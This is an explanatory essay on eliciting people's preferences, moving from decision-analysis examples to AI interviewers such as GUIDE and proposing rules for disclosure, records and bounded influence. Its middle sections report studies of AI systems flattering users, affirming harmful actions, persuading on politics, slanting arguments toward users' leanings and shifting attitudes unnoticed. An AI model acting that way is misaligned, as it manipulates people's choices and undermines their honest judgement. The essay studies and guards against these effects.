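Two sound procedures can still lead the same person to opposite preferences. Suppose surgery offers a patient the most time to live, and a drug offers the best daily life. Surgery scores 1 for time and 0 for daily life, and the drug scores 0 for time and 1 for daily life. If w is the weight she gives to time, surgery is worth w and the drug is worth 1 − w. Her values may only narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.6. One careful interview leads her to a weight of 0.45, so she prefers the drug, and another leads her to 0.55, so she prefers surgery. Both times, she understands the facts, can explain her choice and stands by it.

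Both preferences are then defensible, but not every preference would be. Preferring a second drug that scores 0.3 for time and 0.4 for daily life would be indefensible, because it is worth between 0.34 and 0.36 to her, less than either alternative at every weight in her range. A preference for surgery would also be indefensible if she reached 0.55 only because the interviewer had mentioned an arbitrary number, and she withdrew it when she learned this. If she has no such objection to either interview, the analyst should tell her that her values leave the choice open, and let her make it.

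## How do AI systems elicit preferences, and what new faults do they bring?

The patient who left two careful interviews with different preferences had skilled interviewers, which few people ever do. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can interview anyone at any hour. In AI-mediated elicitation, an AI system chooses or words the questions, interprets the answers, or both. A chatbot does this on a small scale when it asks someone planning a holiday whether they prefer beaches or museums.

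### From an opening message to a recommendation

An AI system that elicits preferences needs a starting set of attributes, a model of the person's preferences, a rule for choosing the next question and a way to update the model after each answer. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes all four for a system of the same name that recommends investment portfolios.

GUIDE's attributes, such as risk tolerance, come from its developers and from a national survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for patterns, such as that cryptocurrency owners tend to accept more risk. A developer can edit or drop each pattern before GUIDE uses it as a first guess about a new user. During the conversation, a language model can propose more attributes, but GUIDE accepts only those that correspond to a measured feature of the portfolios.

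GUIDE models the person with the additive value model. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, rather than a single set. Each answer makes some sets more probable and others less.

A case with two candidates shows the arithmetic. Suppose a tenant's weight for location is either 0.3 or 0.6, with equal probability, and rent takes the rest. The system asks her to choose between the earlier flats A, with the best rent but the worst location, and B, the reverse. With V for the value of a flat, GUIDE's formula for the chance that she picks B is:

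P(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(V(B) − V(A)) ÷ 0.5))

If her weight is 0.3, B is worth 0.3 to her and A is worth 0.7, so she has a 31% chance of picking B. If her weight is 0.6, B is worth 0.6 and A is worth 0.4, so the chance is 60%. If she picks B, the probability that her weight is 0.6 rises from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.31 + 0.60), or 66%. It stays below 100% because the formula allows for people sometimes picking the flat they value less.

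To choose a question, GUIDE calculates how the probabilities would change after each possible answer. It favours the question with the largest expected drop in uncertainty about how the user ranks the options. With P(r) for the probability of a ranking r, the uncertainty is:

H = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

The tenant has two possible rankings, so H starts at 1. The choice between A and B should lower it by about 0.06 on average. A choice between two flats on the same street, one at the best rent and one at the worst, would lower it by only about 0.01, since she would probably take the cheaper flat whatever her weight.

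GUIDE can ask users to choose between two portfolios, say which of two attributes matters more, or confirm a firm rule. A language model puts each question into everyday words. It also scores how strongly users' free-text remarks, such as "I love volatility", bear on each attribute. GUIDE stops asking questions once the ranking has been stable for several rounds.

Other systems have no explicit weights. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask users about their taste in films. They had a larger model order the contents of written viewer profiles from general to specific. They then removed the contents piece by piece, most specific first, and paired each shortened profile with a question that would recover the missing piece. The model trained on these pairs learned to ask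 about broad preferences such as genre first, then details such as favourite directors.

### What a simulated user cannot reveal

Neither team tested its system on people. Tiwari and colleagues invented five investors, including an aggressive young one and a cautious retiree. Each had fixed, hidden weights, and a language model answered questions as that investor. After each of 15 questions, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios. The researchers measured its regret, meaning how far the recommended portfolio scored below the best one under the hidden weights.

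GUIDE's regret averaged 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems started at 0.678 and 0.651, and after five questions GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than theirs. GUIDE's recommendations later got worse for some investors. Tiwari and colleagues think late questions disturbed weights that already fitted well.

These results show that GUIDE can quickly find weights that already exist, but not how its questions affect someone who is still working out her weights. If a leading question had swayed the language model playing the retiree, the retiree's hidden weights would have stayed the same, and the test would have counted the swayed answer as a measurement error. The simulated film viewers' preferences were also fixed, since they answered from a complete profile or said they didn't know.

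Suppose a tenant would have given quietness a weight of 0.4, but gives it 0.5 after the system asks her three questions about noise. In a simulation that scores the system against 0.4, it would lose points for arriving at 0.5. In a study of real people that scores the system against their final answers, the same result would count as a success. Neither score would measure how far the questions had shifted her preference.

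Testing on people therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built a system that turns a short conversation into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". In a study with 30 people, it did better than the alternatives, and participants found it less effort than giving continual feedback. But the method assumes that preferences stay stable while the system is in use, and it revises the rules only to correct errors in eliciting those preferences.

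### A dialogue that asks people to reflect

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) started from the idea that people construct their preferences. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, which scores behaviour so that training can favour what people like. These models usually pool the judgements of many people. Blair and colleagues instead built one for each person, after a conversation meant to help that person work out what they valued.

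In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a character gather apples on a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to others. They had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour:

1. They judged a few varied examples and explained their judgements.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others. They said whether these mattered and why.
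3. The system showed them the example it was least certain about and asked for another explanation.
4. The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples.

A second study used the same method with nine people, who decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid harming someone. Both studies compared the method with a system that chose its examples the same way and collected explanations, but left out the reflective dialogue.

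With reflection, the system matched people's own judgements 68% of the time in the first study, compared with 59% without it. In the second study, it matched them 65% of the time with reflection and 53% without, but that study had only nine people, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. The method needed only four to six examples per person. Simple neural networks trained on 30 examples per person reached 59% in the first study and 79% in the second. Reflection therefore seems most useful when a system has few examples and people disagree.

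The gain is harder to interpret because people had already been through the dialogue when they gave the judgements used for scoring. In interviews, five of the 21 people in the first study said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. For example, the system might suggest that a respectful character picks up rubbish before apples, and someone who had never thought about rubbish might adopt the idea. A system with a record of that exchange would then predict her later judgements better than one without it. The dialogue could have raised accuracy by helping people express a view, by giving them one, or both. Having some people also judge the same examples before the dialogue would help separate these explanations.

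### Do people reward what they say they want?

A system could learn from people's ratings instead of asking what matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two approaches using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important they found seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality or creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so the researchers could compare how one person rated different answers to the same request.

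Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute. The table gives the extra rating points, on a 100-point scale, that a response one standard deviation stronger on an attribute gained for each standard deviation of added priority:

| How the researchers measured the attribute | Extra rating points |
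|---|---|
| One text feature, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality | 0.00 |
| A mix of text features chosen to predict how people perceived responses | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

A response full of names and numbers may still be wrong, so the zero doesn't mean that people ignored their own priorities. The last measure averages many people's impressions of a model, so it doesn't assess the particular response. Even so, it fitted people's priorities clearly better than the single text features did.

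Response length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, although the survey had no question about it. A response one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their specific comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. A question about the importance of "helpfulness" includes no worst or best level, so it has the weakness that swing weights are meant to avoid.

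Ratings also did not provide an easy way to build a personal profile. A general model with no information about the individual ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed in stable ways, but half of them had six or fewer conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well.

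*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that choices can be more informative than descriptions. As few as two choices predicted what people wanted as well as the prompts they had written for an AI system. When asked which method would work better, people often picked the less accurate one. But choices are still subject to the prominence effect, so better prediction doesn't make them the right basis for design.

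### Faults that come with the interviewer

An AI interviewer can reproduce any fault that the 1999 code describes. The table lists some faults that AI-mediated elicitation adds or makes worse. Much of the evidence comes from people writing, searching or discussing politics with an AI system, so it may not fully apply to interviews about preferences.

| Fault | Evidence from elicitation itself | Evidence from other settings |
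|---|---|---|
| The system picks the attributes | Interviews after a reflective dialogue | Essays written with AI suggestions |
| Its wording and examples suggest answers | An experiment that reworded the question | Autocomplete and political conversations |
| The order of questions varies by person | Not yet shown | AI summaries in search results |
| It agrees too readily | Not yet shown | Chatbots that flatter or give advice |
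| It summarises the person's view | People accepting a false record of their choice | Opinions that an AI system wrote up |

A system like GUIDE can limit the attributes people can weigh, even if nobody intends it to. If a saver wants to avoid a company that once treated her brother badly, but the data have no feature for this, GUIDE can't give that wish a weight. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025) describes a tool that leaves more room for revision. People keep three of eight invented options, and a language model infers up to six criteria that might explain their choices. People then refine and rate the criteria. The list may remind them of forgotten objectives, but it may also stop them from looking for others.

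The interviews by Blair and colleagues are direct evidence that suggesting attributes can change which ones people judge by. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds support from an analysis of 1,290 writing sessions. An assistant with a positive slant often suggested points about global connection, while a critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. These topics then appeared in people's essays, though the match was imperfect. The study shows that an AI system can influence which considerations people write about, but not that people would give those considerations more weight in their own decisions.

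### When questions and conversations change the answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) asked people to compare examples of behaviour and changed only the wording of the question, to favour one of two theories of how people judge. The preferences people gave moved towards the theory that the wording favoured. An AI interviewer that words each question afresh could have a similar effect without anyone noticing, since each person might see a different wording.

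Writing with AI can also change the writer's attitudes. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues had an AI assistant suggest sentence completions that favoured one side of a social issue as people wrote about it (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). In a later survey, people's attitudes had moved towards that side. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. A system that offers sample answers to its own questions does something similar, but the researchers biased their assistant on purpose.

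The largest study of conversation also used deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained. Models that gave more facts tended to persuade more, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point.

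An honest interviewer has no such instruction, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which models simply discussed the issues, is more relevant. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, some about policy proposals and a control group about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI policy, though some of this movement must be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice.

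Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studied the same proposals, questioned experts and talked to one another. Average opinion tended to move in similar directions in both. This suggests that not all such influence is distortion, since the models may have supplied facts and considerations that people lacked. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the conversations with AI did not. People may learn from a model some of what they would learn from experts, but still miss the effect of hearing someone disagree.

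People are poor judges of whether an AI system has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, people usually said they trusted the reviews more, but the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tested AI-led interviews about public opinion, and respondents rated the interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality. These ratings show that respondents accepted the interviewer, but they are weak evidence that its questions were neutral. The study also found that people answered in different styles by text and by voice, so the choice between the two may work like a response mode.

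### An order made for one person

A survey researcher can randomize the order of questions so that any order effect is at least unrelated to who is answering. GUIDE chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so the order depends on the person, and its effects become part of the measured differences between people.

Suppose two people would each pay $50 to prevent oil spills if asked about that first and $30 if asked later, like the earlier respondent. One happens to mention the sea in her opening message, so the system starts with oil spills, while the other is asked about them fourth. Their answers differ by $20 although their values are the same. The system would record that the first person cares more about oil spills, and her remark about the sea would seem to confirm it.

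None of these studies has shown this happening with adaptive questions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) offers indirect evidence from 2,004 people. Their attitudes moved towards an AI summary of a debated issue, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the results page than in the middle. Its position did not have this effect on what they intended to do or which policies they supported. In the PRISM data, the random order of the seven importance questions had no clear effect, with shifts of at most 1.4 points out of 100. Order may therefore matter little for simple ratings of familiar qualities, though it mattered much more when people put prices on environmental programmes.

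### Too much agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harm. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Validation from a chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

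An interviewer with this tendency could turn a passing remark into a firm preference. Someone who says she is probably leaning towards surgery might hear three good reasons for it and never consider the recovery time. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the closest evidence on decisions, found that a chatbot's advice moved choices away from people's first leanings on average across 1,500 participants, according to the abstract that Human Progress reprints. Yet when the chatbot replied to standard opening messages that leaned one way or the other, it gave more arguments for the user's side in 24 of 30 decision tasks and more against it in only 2.

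A lopsided list may still contain some points the person had missed. Agreeable language alone doesn't show that a system will entrench a preference, and the effect may differ between a political opinion and a practical choice.

### Accepting someone else's version

Many systems end by telling people what they seem to want. People often don't notice when this summary is wrong, so their chance to object is a weaker safeguard than it should be.

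Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on the kind of task developers use to train AI systems on human preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Some defended the rejected response in detail.

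The task elicited preferences, but the swap was the experimenter's trick, not an AI system's summary. Participants also had no stake in the responses, which were unfamiliar texts, and couldn't compare the two again. Some of their reasons fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it but not objected to the swap. A patient would surely be more likely than they were to notice a summary that named the wrong treatment, but one that slightly overstated her fear of surgery would be harder to catch. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people doing this kind of rating may construct their answers on the spot, particularly when the question is ambiguous or involves values.

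The best evidence on subtler changes comes from a study of AI-assisted writing, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 British adults stated their political opinions and wrote a paragraph explaining them. An AI model then wrote a paragraph expressing each opinion, which participants could edit until it reflected their view. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

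Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme. In another study with 669 writers, explicit warnings about such distortions did not change how often people edited the text or how often they preferred it.

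The distortion was about twice as large when the model had only a numerical rating or bullet points as when it had the writer's full paragraph. That should concern anyone whose system writes a profile from a few choices. The writers approved a version that others read differently, but the study doesn't show that the writers' own opinions changed.

In the experiments in *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films judged a written profile of their inferred preferences, then rated how well it predicted a choice they had not yet made. This is a stronger test than approval alone, because a flattering profile can still predict badly. But people saw the prediction before they rated it, so they might have accepted it for the same reason that Wu's participants accepted the wrong response.

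Merely being asked clarifying questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people making everyday decisions with an AI assistant that either did or did not ask them. Those who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement they had stated. They were most likely to accept an error when it concerned the part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

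## Which rules should an AI system follow when it elicits preferences?

People check an AI system's work less carefully once it has asked them questions, so a sound interview can't depend on users catching the system's mistakes. The system needs its own rules, and the right ones depend on what it will do with the answers.

### Predicting a click or helping with a decision

Payne and colleagues' distinction between prediction and design applies to AI systems too. Suppose Nora is looking for a care home for her elderly father. A website built to predict which one she will click on should learn from clicks on the same page, with the same photograph at the top. A system that helps her decide should keep the photograph from influencing her more than she would want.

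Many commercial systems both predict preferences and help build them. If the website uses its forecasts to choose which homes Nora sees, her next click depends partly on its last forecast, so the site helps build the preference it was meant to predict. A system can ignore the rules for design only if it counts clicks without also deciding what people see.

The ratings that developers collect to train AI models are harder to classify as serving prediction or design. Developers first use them for prediction, since a reward model succeeds if it predicts which response a person will rate higher. But developers then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and millions of people who never rated anything receive those responses. The ratings therefore also guide the system's behaviour, which is a design purpose.

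The ratings, as usually collected, serve neither purpose very well. People rate quickly and with nothing at stake, so their ratings may not predict well what they will want when they rely on the answer, and they have little chance to form a considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges in the PRISM data, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of 683 pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

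These inconsistencies don't simply average out. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were, and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower. Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. That doesn't show the consistent raters were right, and nobody yet knows whether dropping the others would produce a better model. The paper suggests repeating or rewording a small share of the items, a precaution that adds little work. Raters can quickly judge which of two answers gets a date right, but for contested questions, such as what counts as harmful, it seems reasonable to go further and give them time and a chance to revise.

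### Where the rules come from

The table sorts nine rules for systems that help people decide. Some come from published sources, and others are inferences from evidence on how people construct preferences and how AI systems influence them.

| Rule | Relation to the 1999 code | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Check for missing objectives | Carries over | The 1999 code, with a published version for AI |
| Compare response modes | Carries over | An existing check, applied to AI by inference |
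| Allow time and revision | Carries over | Earlier survey and decision research, applied to AI by inference |
| Show more than one structure | Needs changing | An existing remedy, with changes for AI by inference |
| Separate the choice of perspectives from the guess about the person | Needs changing | Inference |
| Disclose the system's influence | New | Proposed laws on warning labels, with a more specific form by inference |
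| Keep a record of the questions | New | Inference from survey practice |
| Let the person edit inferred preferences | New | Published and tested |
| Leave an unsettled preference open | New | Partly published, extended by inference |

### Rules that carry over

Three rules carry over because they guard against faults in how people think, whoever is asking.

People forget objectives when talking to a chatbot, just as they do with an analyst. A language model can propose dozens in seconds, but its lists have faults. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had a small model, GPT-4o mini, write objectives for six decisions that experienced analysts had already studied, such as how to evacuate large buildings. They scored the lists from 1 to 7. The median was 6.25 for being understandable, but only 3 for avoiding redundancy, 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The evacuation lists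 ran to 20 items and still left out the risk to rescuers.

Many items were means to another goal on the same list. A list for driverless cars, for example, included a short response time, which matters mainly because it makes the car safer. Someone who gives points to both response time and safety counts safety twice. Telling the model to leave out such items hardly helped, but giving it techniques for thinking up objectives, along with an expert's criticism of its first attempt, helped much more.

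Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list of objectives before they see the model's, then merge the two, refine the result and check it as a whole. The case for this order still holds for newer models, which probably write better lists, because a more convincing list would be more likely to stop people looking for objectives of their own.

Comparing response modes matters at least as much as before, because a system may learn from whichever answers are easiest to collect, usually choices. It can easily switch to asking for a price or a rating. But software may fit one set of weights to all the answers and hide the conflict between them, so the system should report disagreements before it combines the answers.

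The case for allowing time is stronger with AI than it was with questionnaires. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Everyone advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

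People who talked to a model moved towards personal interests and away from social ones. They moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further on a six-point scale than people who read the summary, mostly because they gave more weight to values such as achievement. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

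A system that records someone's priorities at the end of a conversation may capture priorities that would fade within the hour. Asking again a day or two later is a simple way to guard against this. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which prompting people to reflect on tradeoffs made their stated preferences more stable, though stability alone doesn't make a preference sound.

### Rules that need changing

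A survey designer chooses the attributes and comparisons before meeting the respondent, and critics can read the questionnaire. An AI system chooses them during the conversation, so if it guesses early that Nora favours a care home, it may then suggest comparisons in which care homes look good.

For structure, the system should label each attribute with who proposed it and let Nora remove, merge or add attributes. It should also recalculate the result with the attributes grouped differently. Software can try hundreds of groupings, where a human analyst might try two, and report how often each option wins. Developers need to fix the method for generating the groupings in advance, because that figure would be misleading if the system could choose groupings after seeing the results.

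Perspectives require a bigger change. A human analyst can't forget what a client has just said, but a developer can divide the work between two models. One follows the conversation and estimates Nora's preferences. The other receives only a description of the decision and proposes the comparisons, so it can't tailor them to the first model's estimate. Nora should still suggest her own comparisons before she sees the model's.

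This separation would prevent one kind of steering but not a slant that both models share. In the study of dilemmas, models from three companies moved people's values in almost the same direction, so using a second company's model would not guarantee an independent view. People who know the subject and disagree about it should also review the comparisons.

### Telling people about the influence, and keeping a record

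The 1999 code hardly needed a disclosure rule, because respondents knew that a researcher had written the questions and that everyone received much the same ones. People answering an adaptive system's questions can't see what it chose to ask or why.

The simplest form of disclosure is a warning, which lawmakers in several places have proposed. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered people's trust in it and made it seem less objective. But no label reliably made people less convinced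 they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

One explanation the researchers offer is that a general warning doesn't feel relevant to the reader. A specific warning might work better. The system could tell Nora that it had suggested "distance from you" as an attribute, and that her ranking would change without it. She could act on that more easily than on a general statement that AI may influence her. Nobody has tested whether such notices reduce the AI's influence, so developers shouldn't treat them as a substitute for better questions.

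Specific notices require a record. In an ordinary survey, the questionnaire is most of the record, but an AI interview may never take the same form twice. The system should store every question in order, each answer, the source of each attribute, and the model version. Tiwari and colleagues argue for using language models as the interface to a separate preference model, partly because a language model alone doesn't explicitly represent how uncertain it is about someone's preferences. A separate model would also improve the record, because Nora or a critic could see how much each answer had changed her weights.

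The record would contain details of her father's health and her family's money. She should be able to keep it, show it to her brother or delete it, and the company should need her permission to use it for anything else.

### Correcting the system's guesses

A choice between two options that differ in many ways doesn't show which difference mattered. If Nora prefers a care home that is close to her, has a garden and employs a night nurse, a system may conclude that she chose it for the garden when she chose it for the night nurse.

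*From Weights to Words*, the research on written preference profiles, tested a way for people to correct such guesses. For each subject, a language model first proposed ten dimensions on which the options differ, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each of 20 choices, the system showed some participants three statements about what it had inferred. One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could move it along five levels, from wanting to skip something to loving it. *From Weights to Words* compared the resulting predictions with those of a model that used the same dimensions but ignored the corrections:

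| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 percentage points | No clear change |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 percentage points | +2.6 percentage points |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the corrected profile, even though it predicted their choices no better.

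Letting people edit their profiles can help a system predict their next choice, but it also lets them describe how they want to choose. Nora may delete "prefers the cheapest option" because it describes how she shops when she is tired, not how she wants to choose for her father. The system should keep its forecast of her choices separate from the edited profile and base its advice on the profile. She also needs to be able to add a dimension, which people in the experiment couldn't do because they could only adjust those the language model had proposed.

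### When a preference is unsettled

The 1999 code mainly served studies that needed an answer from every participant, but an AI assistant can often do without one. It must first recognise that a preference is missing, and assumptions built into the software can make this harder. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that studies of how language models choose often assume that a decision-maker must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them.

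A person who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, or their preference may be unsettled. A small improvement to one option can help to tell which. If Nora is indifferent between two care homes, a discount of €10 a month at one should make her prefer it. If the discount leaves her just as torn, her preference is unsettled.

Models tend to fill gaps in people's stated preferences with unstated assumptions. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked which of two sets of items a person would prefer. When the rankings didn't settle the question, all four almost always chose the set with the best single item, even when the other set had 20 items. Their answers rarely identified this as an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some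 tasks, but one model then chose it even when the rankings did settle the question.

Recognising a gap doesn't mean the system has to fill it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for deciding. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be all the complete rankings that fit what the person has said, and let A(p) be the options that would be acceptable under ranking p. The system should act without asking if at least one option is acceptable under all of them:

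A(p₁) ∩ A(p₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

The tenant's flat C suited every ranking, since it beat the other two flats at every weight. If each ranking allows some option but no option suits them all, the system should ask the question that would decide between the rankings. If nothing meets the person's requirements, more questions about preferences won't help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

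Li and colleagues tested this on 4,320 tasks, half of which called for acting at once. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time. It erred on 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, but on fewer than 1% of those that needed a question or a changed requirement. Claude Sonnet 5's error rates on these two groups were 22% and 4%. Both models did better when the instructions spelled out what an answer must contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking. With these instructions, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 95% of matched pairs on a subset of the tasks, up from 86%. Developers could immediately start having systems write out this evidence before asking anything.

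These tasks were puzzles in which the missing preference existed and somebody could supply it. A real person may not have a preference yet, and a pointed question may make her invent one to be polite. The rule should therefore also require the system to accept "I don't know yet" as an answer and then look for a step that keeps the main options available.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

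All these rules govern particular parts of a conversation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on its overall effect. They argue that AI systems inevitably help to form what people want, so developers should control that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. While a system tries to improve someone's well-being, it would have to respect five constraints:

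- Inner coherence limits how much conflict there may be between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her short-term wants and her lasting values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back at the end on what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move her preferences.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind her preferences do not, on average, get worse.
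- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to protect her future options more strongly when it is less sure what she wants.

The constraint on influence compares two paths. Write θₜ for a person's preferences at step t, π for the way the system behaves, and π₀ for a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. With E for an average and d for a measure of distance, the gap between the paths is:

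Δₜ = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The system must keep every gap below one cap and the sum of the gaps below another:

Δₜ ≤ δ for every step t, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Suppose the tenant's weight for quietness would have stayed at 0.40 without the system's questions about noise, and three such questions raise it to 0.44, 0.48 and then 0.50. The gaps from 0.40 are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to 0.22. If δ is 0.12 and B is 0.30, the system has respected both caps. It then asks about rent, which doesn't change her weight for quietness, but the gap of 0.10 counts again and brings the total to 0.32, which exceeds B.

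Counting a lasting shift at every step may be sensible, since a lasting change matters more than a brief one, but it makes the total depend on the conversation's length. The cap on each step limits the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. A single question could move her weight from 0.40 to 0.52 without exceeding the cap.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the baseline, the caps and the measure of distance open. Minimal intervention is an awkward baseline for a constructed preference, because someone who has never weighed quietness against rent may have no earlier weighting to compare with the new one. The alternative is to compare two ways of asking, but then whoever picks the comparison can make a system look harmless. For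 example, a chain of care homes could use its own sales interview as the baseline. An outside body should therefore set the baseline and the caps before anyone sees the results.

The study of dilemmas by Rahman and colleagues suggests to what extent such a distance can be measured. People who read a fixed summary served as a baseline, which was needed because their values also drifted a little. The gap from this baseline was clear just after the conversation but close to zero one task later, so a developer could pass the test by measuring late.

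The study also shows why the method works for groups but not for one person. Its short questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.76, and people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.84. If the combined score was about that reliable, measurement error would typically change one person's result by about 0.6 points between two questionnaires, which is more than the average effect of the conversation. A company could find out whether its system moves users on average, but not how far it had moved Nora. Group averages can also hide influence, since a system that pushed half its users one way and half the other would appear to have no effect.

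A cap also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If Nora learns that a care home has no nurse at night, her preference should change a lot. Bounded influence is therefore more useful as a warning than as a strict limit. A developer could give a small random share of willing users a fixed questionnaire instead of the adaptive interview. If the two groups' preferences differed by more than the cap, the developer would have to find out why.

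### Choosing care for a parent

Suppose Nora uses a system that follows all these rules. Her father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice. Carers could visit him at home for €2,600 a month, or he could move to a care home near her for €3,400.

The system first tells her that it will choose the questions, that they may affect what she comes to prefer, and that she can read the full record at any time. Her father needs a fall alarm whichever option she chooses, so the system suggests ordering one and asks nothing further about it.

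Nora lists her objectives as safety, cost and keeping her job. When the system warns her that most people leave out important objectives and asks for more, she adds seeing his friends. The system offers suggestions only after that, and marks each one as its own. She rejects "supervision at night", because it is part of safety, but accepts "what he wants himself". The system can't learn that from Nora, so it suggests that she ask him. He tells her that he would hate to give up his chess club, and she finds out that the care home would drive him there.

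She then weights the attributes while looking at the worst and best level of each. The care home ranks first whether the system treats safety as one attribute or divides it into falls and medication. For comparison, she thinks of a neighbour who was happy in a care home. The model that selects perspectives has no information about her leanings, and it proposes two more, a good month and a bad month under each arrangement.

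Next, the system compares response modes. Nora picks the care home when asked to choose, but when asked how much more per month it would be worth paying for the care home than for visits, she says €300. The care home costs €800 more, so the two answers conflict.

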